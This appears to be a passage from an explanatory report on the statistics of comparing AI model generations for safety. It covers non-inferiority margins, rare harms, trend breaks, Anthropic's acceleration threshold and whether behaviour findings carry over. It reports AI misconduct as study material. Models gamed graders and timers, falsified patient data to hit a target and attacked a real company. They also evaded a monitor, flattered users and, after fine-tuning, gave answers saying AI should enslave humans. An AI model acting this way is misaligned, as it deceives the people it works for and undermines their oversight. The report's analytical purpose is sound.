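If Heron 1 and Heron 2 disagree on 20% of tasks, the developer needs about 495 tasks to exclude a 5-point rise. Singh found a median disagreement of 12% in 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. At that rate, the developer would need only about 300 tasks. Two models from separate pretraining runs probably disagree more often. If their successes were completely unrelated, they would disagree on 48% of tasks, and pairing would not reduce the number of tasks needed.

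| Margin | Tasks per model, different tasks | Same tasks, 20% disagreement | Same tasks, 12% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 297 | 124 | 74 |
| 5 points | 1,190 | 495 | 297 |
| 2 points | 7,420 | 3,090 | 1,850 |
| 1 point | 29,700 | 12,400 | 7,420 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, recommends paired comparisons whenever practical. Miller calculates that, under reasonable assumptions, a test needs about 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

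Automated tests can reach these sizes, but studies with people usually can't. If 30 beginners worked with each Heron model and 6 in each group succeeded, the upper bound on the increase in success rate would still be 17 percentage points. A developer that repeats the six-week biology study would learn a lot from watching the participants and asking the biologists, but should not expect the success rates to prove that the models are equal.

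Two models can also get the same score and behave differently. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model scored exactly the same as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of the answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. If Heron 2 refuses some requests that Heron 1 answered and answers an equal number that Heron 1 refused, the average is unchanged, but people who want to misuse Heron 2 will look for the requests it answers. The developer should therefore compare the models separately for each kind of harm and look at the individual requests on which they differ.

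### Harms too rare to compare

Some failures are so rare that neither model may show any during testing. The formula for two proportions doesn't work in that case, because it gives a bound of zero however few trials there were.

The "rule of three" works better. If a model fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

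$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To show at the same confidence level that a model fails less than once in 10,000 trials, the developer needs 30,000 trials without a failure.

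If neither of two models fails in testing, we still know little about which is safer. Suppose Heron 1 leaks a customer's password once in 10,000 jobs and Heron 2 does so once in 500. Heron 2 leaks passwords twenty times as often, but it would still have about a 55% chance of completing 300 test jobs without a leak.

But 300 clean trials can be strong evidence against a common fault. If Heron 2 still cheated in 3 of every 100 programming jobs, it would have less than a 1 in 9,000 chance of getting through 300 jobs without cheating once. The developer could reasonably conclude that Heron 2 cheats less than Heron 1 on jobs like those in the test, as long as the testers can recognise cheating.

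Detecting very rare harms takes too many random trials to be practical, so developers have to search for failures deliberately with hostile prompts and unusual situations. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. A developer can compare how much effort it takes to make each model fail, if the same people search equally hard in both.

### Small steps along a chain

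Suppose five releases in a row each pass a test for being less than 3 percentage points worse than the previous release. Together, the results guarantee only that the last model is less than $5 \times 3 = 15$ points worse than the original. If the original solved 20% of the dangerous tasks, the last model could solve almost 35%.

That is the worst case, because a model that is a full 3 points worse has only a 5% chance of passing. But larger tests don't solve the problem, because with enough tasks a model that is 2.5 points worse will pass almost every time, and five such steps add up to 12.5 points. The chance that at least one of the five bounds is wrong can also be as high as 25%. Reynolds warns that evidence can look independent when it isn't, because of shared data or ancestry. Five comparisons on one benchmark also all miss whatever that benchmark doesn't measure.

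Medical researchers call this kind of drift "biocreep". *A victim of its own progress* describes how it could happen with migraine drugs. If drug B proves non-inferior to drug A, and drug C then proves non-inferior to B, doctors may assume that C keeps most of A's benefit, although nobody has compared C with A or with a placebo.

Researchers disagree about how common biocreep is. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, studied the margins of 174 trials. Assuming that 69% of new treatments were at least slightly worse than the standard ones, they found that a treatment that passed the median trial had a 56% chance of being worse. If only half of new treatments were worse, the average chance was 36%. "Worse" here includes tiny differences, so a worse treatment could still be acceptable.

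In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated biocreep and found that it was rare unless the "constancy assumption" failed. This assumption holds that the reference drug works as well in the new trial as it did in earlier ones. The equivalent assumption is doubtful for AI models, because prompts and tools keep improving and can change what an old model can do.

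The remedy is to use a fixed reference. *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing margins at least partly on the placebo trials of the reference drug. The Heron developer could likewise compare every release with Heron 1, the model the biologists studied, and allow it to be at most 3 points worse. If each release is 1 point worse than the last, the fourth release after Heron 1 exceeds the margin and should fail. The developer could get the same protection over five releases by comparing each with the previous one and allowing a drop of only 0.6 points, but each comparison would take about 82,000 tasks per model instead of 3,300.

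To test whether Heron 2 is as safe as Heron 1, the developer has to keep Heron 1 usable and test it again with current prompts and tools. If the developer compared Heron 2's new score with Heron 1's score from the spring, it couldn't tell whether a difference came from the model or from the test. If the retest shows that Heron 1 is much more capable than the biologists thought, it is no longer enough for Heron 2 to be no worse than Heron 1.

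### Where the calculation goes wrong

A confidence bound accounts for chance in which tasks a model gets and how it answers them, but not for flaws in the test's design. In a non-inferiority test, those flaws usually help the developer. If a drug company runs a careless trial to show a benefit, it may miss the benefit and lose the approval, but if the trial is meant to show that two drugs are similar, carelessness can make them look more alike than they are. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, when just 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring a drug non-inferior can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

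Saturated benchmarks, on which models already score near the maximum, also hide differences between models. If Heron 1 solves 98% of the tasks, no successor can score more than 2 points higher, so every successor passes a test that allows a 3-point increase. Testing both models behind a filter that blocks most dangerous requests would also make them look alike. To guard against this, the developer can also test a model it knows to be more dangerous than Heron 1. If the test can't distinguish that model from Heron 1, it can't show that Heron 2 is as safe as Heron 1. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a check like this. It also compares a model with itself, which should show no difference. This second check is useful because, according to *evalci* (2026), a model's results can differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between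 two models.

Unequal elicitation is harder to detect, and adding tasks makes the result more precise without correcting the bias. Scoring rules can also skew a comparison. When Singh changed how a program extracted one model's answers to maths questions, the model's score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, even though what it had written was the same. Outsiders often can't check whether two tests used the same conditions. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of reported results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them.

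The developer can allow for such errors by adding its estimate of the largest likely bias to the upper bound. If uneven elicitation could hide a 3-point difference, a 5-point margin leaves only 2 points for chance variation. The test would then need about 7,420 tasks per model instead of 1,190, so making elicitation more equal is usually a better use of money than adding tasks.

Related tasks make the bound too narrow. Ten versions of one laboratory problem contain less information than ten different problems, because a model that solves one version will probably solve the others. If every problem has $k$ versions and the results within a problem have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ tasks are worth only about

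$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.5, 1,190 tasks are worth 216, and the bound for two equal scores widens from 3.3 points to 7.8. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error (the usual measure of chance variation) three times as large on one reading test. If the ExploitBench attempts were related to the same degree, Opus 5's upper bound would change from −2.9 to +7.4 points, and the result would no longer exclude a substantial increase.

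A developer that runs many tests also has to decide how to combine the results. If Heron 2 must pass all of 20 independent tests, each with 80% power, it has about a 1% chance of doing so even if it is exactly as safe as Heron 1. Raising the power of each test to 99% would increase that chance to about 82%, but would require roughly 3,030 tasks per model for each test. If the developer can instead choose one favourable result out of the 20, a model that is worse by the full margin on every test has a 64% chance of passing at least one. The FDA recommends planning the order of tests in advance and using wider intervals where necessary. It would make sense for the Heron developer to choose a few important tests before seeing any results, require the model to pass all of them, and publish the results of the rest.

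## Evidence that a new model breaks with the past

A new model may fail a test of equal safety only because the test was too small, so failing doesn't show that the model is different. Anyone who claims a difference needs separate evidence for it. In the Heron example, the biosecurity researcher says that Heron 2 has gained laboratory skills that Heron 1 lacked, and the developer says that Heron 2 has lost the habit of cheating. Both are claiming a discontinuity, which is a change that is larger than the record of earlier models would lead one to expect, or of a different kind.

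Progress at the usual rate is not a discontinuity. If every Heron model gains about 5 points on a capability index, a 5-point gain in the next one is expected. That model may still be dangerous, because steady progress can carry it past a capability threshold.

### Three kinds of break

Suppose that the scores of earlier models lie close to a line, $y = a + bt$, where $t$ is time. If something changes at time $T$, later models may follow

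$$y = a + bt + J + c\,(t - T).$$

$J$ is a jump in level. If only the level changes, later models are $J$ points better than the old line predicts but improve at the old pace. A change of slope, $c$, means progress has sped up, so the gap to the old line keeps growing. The remaining kind of break is a new ability, such as operating laboratory equipment, or a new training method, and it may not show up in an index.

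The first model after a break can't show whether the level or the slope of the trend has changed. A result 6 points above the old line could be a one-off gain or the start of a faster trend. If the next two models are also about 6 points above the old line, only the level has changed, but if they are 12 and 18 points above it, the slope has changed.

A new type of model can bring both a one-off jump in capability and faster progress afterwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each predicted models it had not been fitted to. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from separate lines for reasoning models (which work through a problem in writing before answering) and for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the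 others.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no break. This benchmark gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions, though WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. So even a well-documented break in the overall trend is weak evidence against a finding about something like persuasion.

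### Forecasting the next model

To test for a jump, an evaluator fits a line to earlier models' scores, forecasts the next model's score, and compares the actual score with a prediction interval, the range in which it should fall if the trend has continued. The evaluator should choose the line and the interval before seeing the new score.

Suppose eight models came out at equal intervals, and their scores follow a trend line that rises 5 points per model. The residual standard deviation, which is the typical distance of a score from the line, is 2 points. The line reaches 40 at the eighth model, so the forecast for the ninth is 45. The ninth scores 51, which is 6 points, or three standard deviations, above the line. Many people would call that a clear break.

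The 95% prediction interval is

$$45 \pm t^{*} s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(t_9 - \bar t)^2}{\sum (t_i - \bar t)^2}} = 45 \pm 2.447 \times 2 \times \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{4.5^2}{42}} \approx 45 \pm 6.2.$$

The ninth model is therefore just inside the interval. The interval is wide because the evaluator doesn't know exactly where the true line runs, and an error in the estimated slope shifts the prediction more at the end of the series than in the middle. The residual deviation of 2 is also only an estimate from eight models, so the multiplier $t^{*}$ is 2.447 instead of the usual 1.96.

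With five earlier models instead of eight, the interval would be ±9.2, and with twenty it would be ±4.6. Developers usually have few models, so they can detect only large jumps. In the example, a model with a true jump of 6 points would land outside the interval only about half the time. The jump would have to be about 8.5 points, almost two steps' worth of progress, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

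A second model helps a lot. If the tenth is also 6 points above the line, the average of the two is outside its own interval of ±5.4 points, and the evaluator has good evidence of a break. The evaluator could also have tested only for a rise, since an unexpectedly weak model isn't a worry. The one-sided limit is 4.9 points, which the ninth model would have exceeded. Choosing this test in advance is defensible, but switching to it after seeing the result of 51 is cheating. Someone who checks every release against a 95% interval should expect about one false alarm in twenty releases even if nothing ever changes.

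The forecast also helps in carrying earlier findings over to a new model. If the index is a fair guide to the danger and the danger starts at 60, the developer can expect the ninth model to stay below that level, since the forecast's upper limit is 51.2. If the danger starts at 50, the developer needs to test the model even if it is exactly on trend.

### What can look like a break

A change to a test can produce a jump in scores by itself. In April 2026, while testing Claude Mythos Preview, a much larger model than its predecessors, Anthropic found that a bug in its evaluations had limited models to 200,000 tokens (word fragments) when they could read a million at once. If Anthropic had fixed this only for the new model, part of any gain would have come from the fix. It reran the tests on the previous model, and Anthropic's earlier decisions still stood.

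Better elicitation has the same effect, and so does contamination, where a model has seen the answers. In a forecasting task, Mythos Preview contaminated its own test by finding the data that the grader would use and training its forecasting model on them. In another task, it moved the work to a part of the program that the timer didn't measure. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the scores. An evaluator who missed them would have recorded a leap in research skill when the model had actually found a new way to cheat.

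A steeper trend doesn't always mean that progress has become unusually fast. If developers start releasing models more often, progress can seem to speed up on a chart with one point per release, so Epoch AI also ran its analysis on daily values. A slow stretch just before the break also makes ordinary progress afterwards look fast.

A nearly saturated test can also mislead, because one lucky answer can look like a surge in ability. Capability indexes convert the share of tasks solved, $p$, into an ability score, which in the simplest version is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. On a test of 100 tasks, going from 50 to 51 correct raises the score by 0.04, while going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70.

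METR's time horizon is hard to measure once a model solves some of the hardest tasks in the test set. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR originally estimated that it doubled every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time in newer data at about 3.5 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year instead of threefold. But Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR struggled to put an upper limit on its ability, and Understanding AI concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in the preceding months was real or a statistical artifact. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that such capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

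### The old dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance while larger ones did much better. They called the larger models' abilities on these tasks "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method often made the improvement look sudden.

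For example, if a task has ten steps that all have to be right, a model that gets each step right with probability $q$ completes the task with probability $q^{10}$.

| Each step right | Whole task right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who marks only finished tasks sees almost nothing and then a leap. Someone who marks each step sees steady improvement.

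Schaeffer's explanation accounts for many of the early examples, but it doesn't seem to explain all of them. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that, even with smoother scoring, models perform no better than chance on some tasks until their general skill at predicting text passes a certain point.

The dispute matters less for safety than it seems to. An attacker who needs all ten steps to succeed gets little from a model that completes each step 70% of the time and a great deal from one that completes each step 95% of the time, so the danger jumps even though the underlying skill grew smoothly. Schaeffer's side of the dispute implies that evaluators should score the steps as well as the finished task, because improvement on the steps gives warning of the jump. To do this, evaluators have to know in advance which steps matter.

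### Claude Mythos Preview

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic began to track how quickly its models were improving. It calculated a capability index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Using only the Claude models that had set a new high on release, it fitted one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, splitting the series in turn at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. Across the three splits, the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one.

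This method can turn a single high score into a change of slope. In the Heron example, suppose the first eight models lie exactly on the line and the ninth is 6 points above it. A line fitted to the eighth and ninth models is 2.2 times as steep as the old one. If the later line starts at the seventh model, the ratio is 1.6, and if it starts at the sixth, 1.4. All three apparent accelerations come from one model's score, which might just be luck, and their size depends mainly on where the evaluator splits the series.

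Anthropic disclosed most of these limitations. It wrote that the error bars for Mythos Preview were quite large, that few benchmarks were hard enough to place the model precisely, and that it did not know whether the trend would continue. It also checked whether each earlier model would have looked like a break from the trend, given only the data available when that model was released. More developers should run this check.

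Anthropic fitted a line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, which had gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, the next release, was only 1.0 point above it, within the error bars. Assuming the eight models were evenly spaced in time, a 5.8-point gap would be outside the 95% prediction interval only if the typical scatter around the line was below about 1.9 points.

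*Opus 4.7 Part 1* takes the return to the trend line as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger, and adds that Anthropic had probably evaluated it after a longer delay than other models. On that reading, Mythos Preview was a jump, and the smaller Opus models were still improving at the old pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* instead explores what would follow if time horizons doubled every month from Mythos Preview onwards, setting aside the possibility that the model was an outlier.

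Anthropic cared about the cause because its policy concerns progress that AI itself speeds up. It gave four reasons for thinking that this bend had another cause. The people who made the advances told the company they had little help from AI. The slope reflected work done with earlier, weaker models, so it could not be used to judge what Mythos Preview would contribute. When Anthropic looked into early claims that the model had made major discoveries, the discoveries turned out to be smaller than claimed. Finally, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because research also needs computing power to try ideas out.

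The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic conceded that they are also the evidence it can least substantiate in public. The timing argument is correct but uncomfortable, because it means that a slope always shows a model's effect one generation late.

The productivity figure drew the most criticism. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it, or else say that it didn't find the survey very meaningful. METR (2026) raised similar doubts about an earlier survey in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse.

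Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### Doubled progress at Anthropic

Anthropic's current policy defines this kind of acceleration. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. "Double" means two years of progress in one, or twice the slope on a capability index that rises in a straight line.

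The new rate has to be double the rate that Anthropic would have expected, and also double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. The second baseline sensibly guards against a slow stretch. It matters whether other developers' progress counts towards that baseline, but the policy doesn't specify this.

In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. METR read the private version. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just under 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two",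 which is hard to dispute when nobody can measure the speed-up to within a few per cent. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR published its own estimate the same day, 5 November, after eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's staff and internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Based on all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as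 between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 deserves more attention than the confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, the wider range comes from changing assumptions such as how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The METR team was not unanimous about the conclusion.

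Some news coverage omitted part of this uncertainty. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) does include METR's warnings that the index may not reflect broader work and that overfitting to benchmarks could have inflated the estimate.

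METR's data on newer, unreleased models made a lasting change of slope look more plausible than a one-time jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the points also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, which would still be a large acceleration but well short of double. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, draws a much more alarming conclusion, that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI by itself) perhaps less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong. His extrapolation also needs the slope to keep rising, which a jump does not support.

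The cause is also disputed. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the commentator nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation, that Anthropic may simply have gotten the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited coding agents because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress showed a similar break only in late 2025. METR's figures are compatible with this explanation. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4-fold, and one explanation it considered was that Anthropic's earlier scores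 had been understated. If the policy's baseline includes OpenAI's progress since 2024, Anthropic may not have doubled the baseline rate of progress.

The two accounts make different predictions. If reasoning training explains the break, Anthropic's slope should stay roughly constant at the new rate, as OpenAI's did. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the slope should keep rising as the models improve. A few more generations of models would help settle which account is right.

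Anthropic's staff polls are some help too, though not much. In October, staff estimated in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. In April, Anthropic had reckoned that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the fourfold one it saw then, so about fortyfold. If progress $P$ grows as a fixed power of productivity $u$, then

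$$P = u^{k}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln 40} \approx 0.19,$$

and a twelvefold uplift speeds up progress about 1.6 times. That is in the same region as METR's guess, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and people voting with emoji have not thought hard about the difference between 12 and 6.

Outsiders can't go much further, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the public has only METR's opinion of the redacted evidence, which METR considered far from ideal.

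On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and explicitly not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because it says "observe or expect". That wording is reasonable, since a company that waited until the slope had clearly doubled would learn of the change only after it had happened. Expectations are much harder for outsiders to check, but that matters less here because the announcement went against Anthropic's own interest. The same wording would be a poor basis for an exemption, which would serve the company's interest.

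### OpenAI's Astra

When OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in August 2026, it had only preliminary evidence that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Later tests confirmed the rating.

The concern was a new kind of ability that could open new routes to severe harm. Whether Astra was above or below a trend line had little bearing on that, because a model that reached Critical on schedule would need the same protection as one that reached it a year early.

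OpenAI was right to act on evidence that would not have passed a prediction-interval test. A false alarm would have delayed some of the work, but carrying on could have done much more harm. The unmonitored model that broke into Hugging Face that summer shows that people may not notice in time when a model breaks with the past.

### Whether a known cause should count for more than a score

In the dispute over Heron 2's biology skills, the biosecurity researcher relies on the laboratory data, which are a known change in the model's training, while the developer relies on an unchanged quiz score.

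The researcher has the better argument for a new test. A training change shows where to look, and it is known before any test has been run. It also changes what a surprising score means. In the nine-model example, a reading 6 points above the line is at most about ten times as likely if there was a jump as if there was none. Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{odds of a jump after the score} = \text{odds before} \times 10.$$

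Suppose a new model gets a score that is ten times as likely if a jump has occurred as if it hasn't. If the developer changed nothing important and jumps happen in about one release in twenty, the score raises the chance of a jump from about 5% to about 35%. If the developer used a new training method that produces a jump half the time, the same score raises the chance from 50% to about 91%.

But we can know a cause without knowing how large its effect is, and many promising training changes do very little. People can also easily find causes after seeing the results. Different people have attributed the rise in Anthropic's index to model size, reasoning training and AI assistance, and each explanation fits at least part of the chart. A cause is much stronger evidence if someone names it before the scores arrive and predicts which abilities will change and which won't. For example, the researcher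 could predict that Heron 2 would get better at troubleshooting experiments but not at persuasion.

The cause of a gain matters a great deal for a forecast, because a gain from one larger model will not repeat every few months, while a gain from automated research might. It hardly matters, however, when judging whether Astra can break into well-defended systems.

A known and relevant change in training should be enough to reopen a favourable finding, even when the scores look the same, but not to discard an adverse one. Stricter grading is a plausible reason for Heron 2 to cheat less, but the developer also needs to measure a fall in cheating before it drops the approvals. Outsiders will usually have to take the developer's word for the cause, because companies guard their training methods closely, which is another reason to ask for the measurement.

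## Whether findings about behaviour carry over

The Heron developer wants to drop the human approvals because it believes that Heron 2 no longer cheats. This is a claim about propensity, meaning what a model tends to do in use, whereas the dispute over Heron 2's biology skills is about capability, meaning what a model can do when testers push it to its best. Developers can often rank models by capability and infer that a weaker one is below some threshold, but they can't do the same for propensity. A pretrained model can already write lies, excuses and honest reports of failure, because its training data contains all of them. Post-training largely determines which of these users get, and it can change the mix without changing the model's abilities.

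### Weaker models can behave worse

Anthropic cleared Claude Haiku 5.5 on capability by comparing it with stronger models, but on alignment risk it acknowledged in its summary that a less capable model "can still pose this kind of risk". Sonnet 5 was an earlier example. In June, Anthropic found that it behaved better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures but worse than the more capable Opus and Mythos models.

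Stronger models don't always behave better either. Anthropic gave its autumn models 61 harmful coding requests, ten times each, and 112 harmful tasks on a computer.

| Model | Refused harmful coding requests | Refused harmful computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |

Haiku is by far the weakest of the four models, yet it refused slightly more often than Opus 5.5 in both tests. With so few requests, gaps of three or four percentage points may be due to chance, but the tests show no link between a model's strength and its refusal rate that a developer could rely on.

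A successor can improve in one respect and get worse in another. Sonnet 5.5 misled users less than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight measures. But in a test that pressed the models to say things they believed were false, Sonnet 5.5 did so more often. Evaluators therefore have to judge separately, for each kind of honesty, whether a finding about one model carries over to its successor.

Some test results mix propensity with capability. Anthropic checked whether its models could complete a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor noticing. When the monitor could not see the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one version of the test and Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time. Haiku's figure was low partly because the monitor caught most of its attempts and partly because it often declined to try. In symbols,

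$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{unnoticed} \mid \text{tries}).$$

A less skilled model will probably do worse on the second factor, so a developer can carry that part of the finding over with some confidence. The first factor is a propensity, which further training could change.

The harm a bad propensity can do also depends on the model's capability. According to *Section 4a*, an online summary of the alignment chapter in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic called that model its best-aligned so far "by a significant margin" but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because a new model that misbehaves half as often as the old one but does four times as much damage each time is twice as dangerous.

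### Nine model families on the same forty scenarios

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models behave better from one generation to the next. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, gives a model a job on a simulated computer, a set of rules, and a performance target that gives it an incentive to break them. In one scenario, the model has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. The model Minimax-M2.7 declared the other 25 patients' laboratory results "data entry errors" and overwrote them.

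Each of the 40 scenarios comes in two versions, so each model has 80 runs. One version orders the model to reach the target, while the other only makes the target attractive. Four leading models grade every run from 0 to 5, without grading their own, and a median of 3 or more counts as an intentional violation. At least three of the four graders agreed on whether a run scored 3 or more in 96.5% of runs.

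For nine product families, the researchers ran a 2025 model and its successor on the same scenarios.

| Family | Versions | Older model | Newer model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| Qwen (small) | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
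| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| Minimax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Qwen (large) | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

Violations became less common in five families and more common in four, about the split nine coin tosses would give. Only two of these changes, the increases for Grok and GPT, are clearly larger than chance variation. If no family had really changed and the nine comparisons were independent, two or more increases that clear would occur about 2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for both. Average severity fell clearly for GLM, Minimax and Gemini. GPT-5.5 committed violations more than three times as often as GPT-5.1, which shows that a successor can behave much worse, although the results don't show that newer models generally do.

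The models could usually recognise their violations as unethical, but this did not stop them from committing them. When the researchers later had Grok 4.20 grade its own runs, it rated 46 of its 49 violations as unethical.

Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs of ODCV-Bench. Li and colleagues treat these as 40 clean results because the two versions of each scenario are so alike. That puts an upper limit of 8.8% on the share of scenarios in which the model would fail. But this finding did not carry over even to the same model in a different kind of task. In September 2026 Anthropic described a hacking exercise in which Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and it had recognised that the company was real.

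In ODCV-Bench, the setting affected violation rates more than the model generation did. In two scenarios, a model checks experimental data against a statistical threshold and writes a report. Models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for a grant renewal. A developer who tested the old model on one of these scenarios and the new model on the other would see a large difference, even though the two models might behave the same way in the same scenario.

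The benchmark's scenarios are also artificial, nearly half concern healthcare, and the models work only through a command line. No person checked the graders' scores. Li and colleagues claim only that the benchmark can compare models on the same scenarios. They rule out using it to estimate how often models misbehave in real use or to explain why one version differs from another.

Running and grading all 21 models cost an estimated $1,500 to $2,500, or about $100 per model, and took an estimated 30 to 60 hours. Carrying over a finding about cheating therefore saves a developer almost no time or money compared with skipping the six-week biology study, at least where an automated test of this kind exists.

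### How little training it takes

A developer can change a model's behaviour without giving it any notable new ability. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, praised bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

That May, OpenAI explained that it had combined several changes that had each looked helpful by themselves, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Results on its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on its release measured flattery. A rule requiring new tests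 only when capability rises would also have let this update through.

Training on one subject can also affect behaviour on unrelated ones. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class. The flawed code was the same, so the model had apparently learned something from the deceit. In the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, some models gave misaligned answers as much as 50% of the time.

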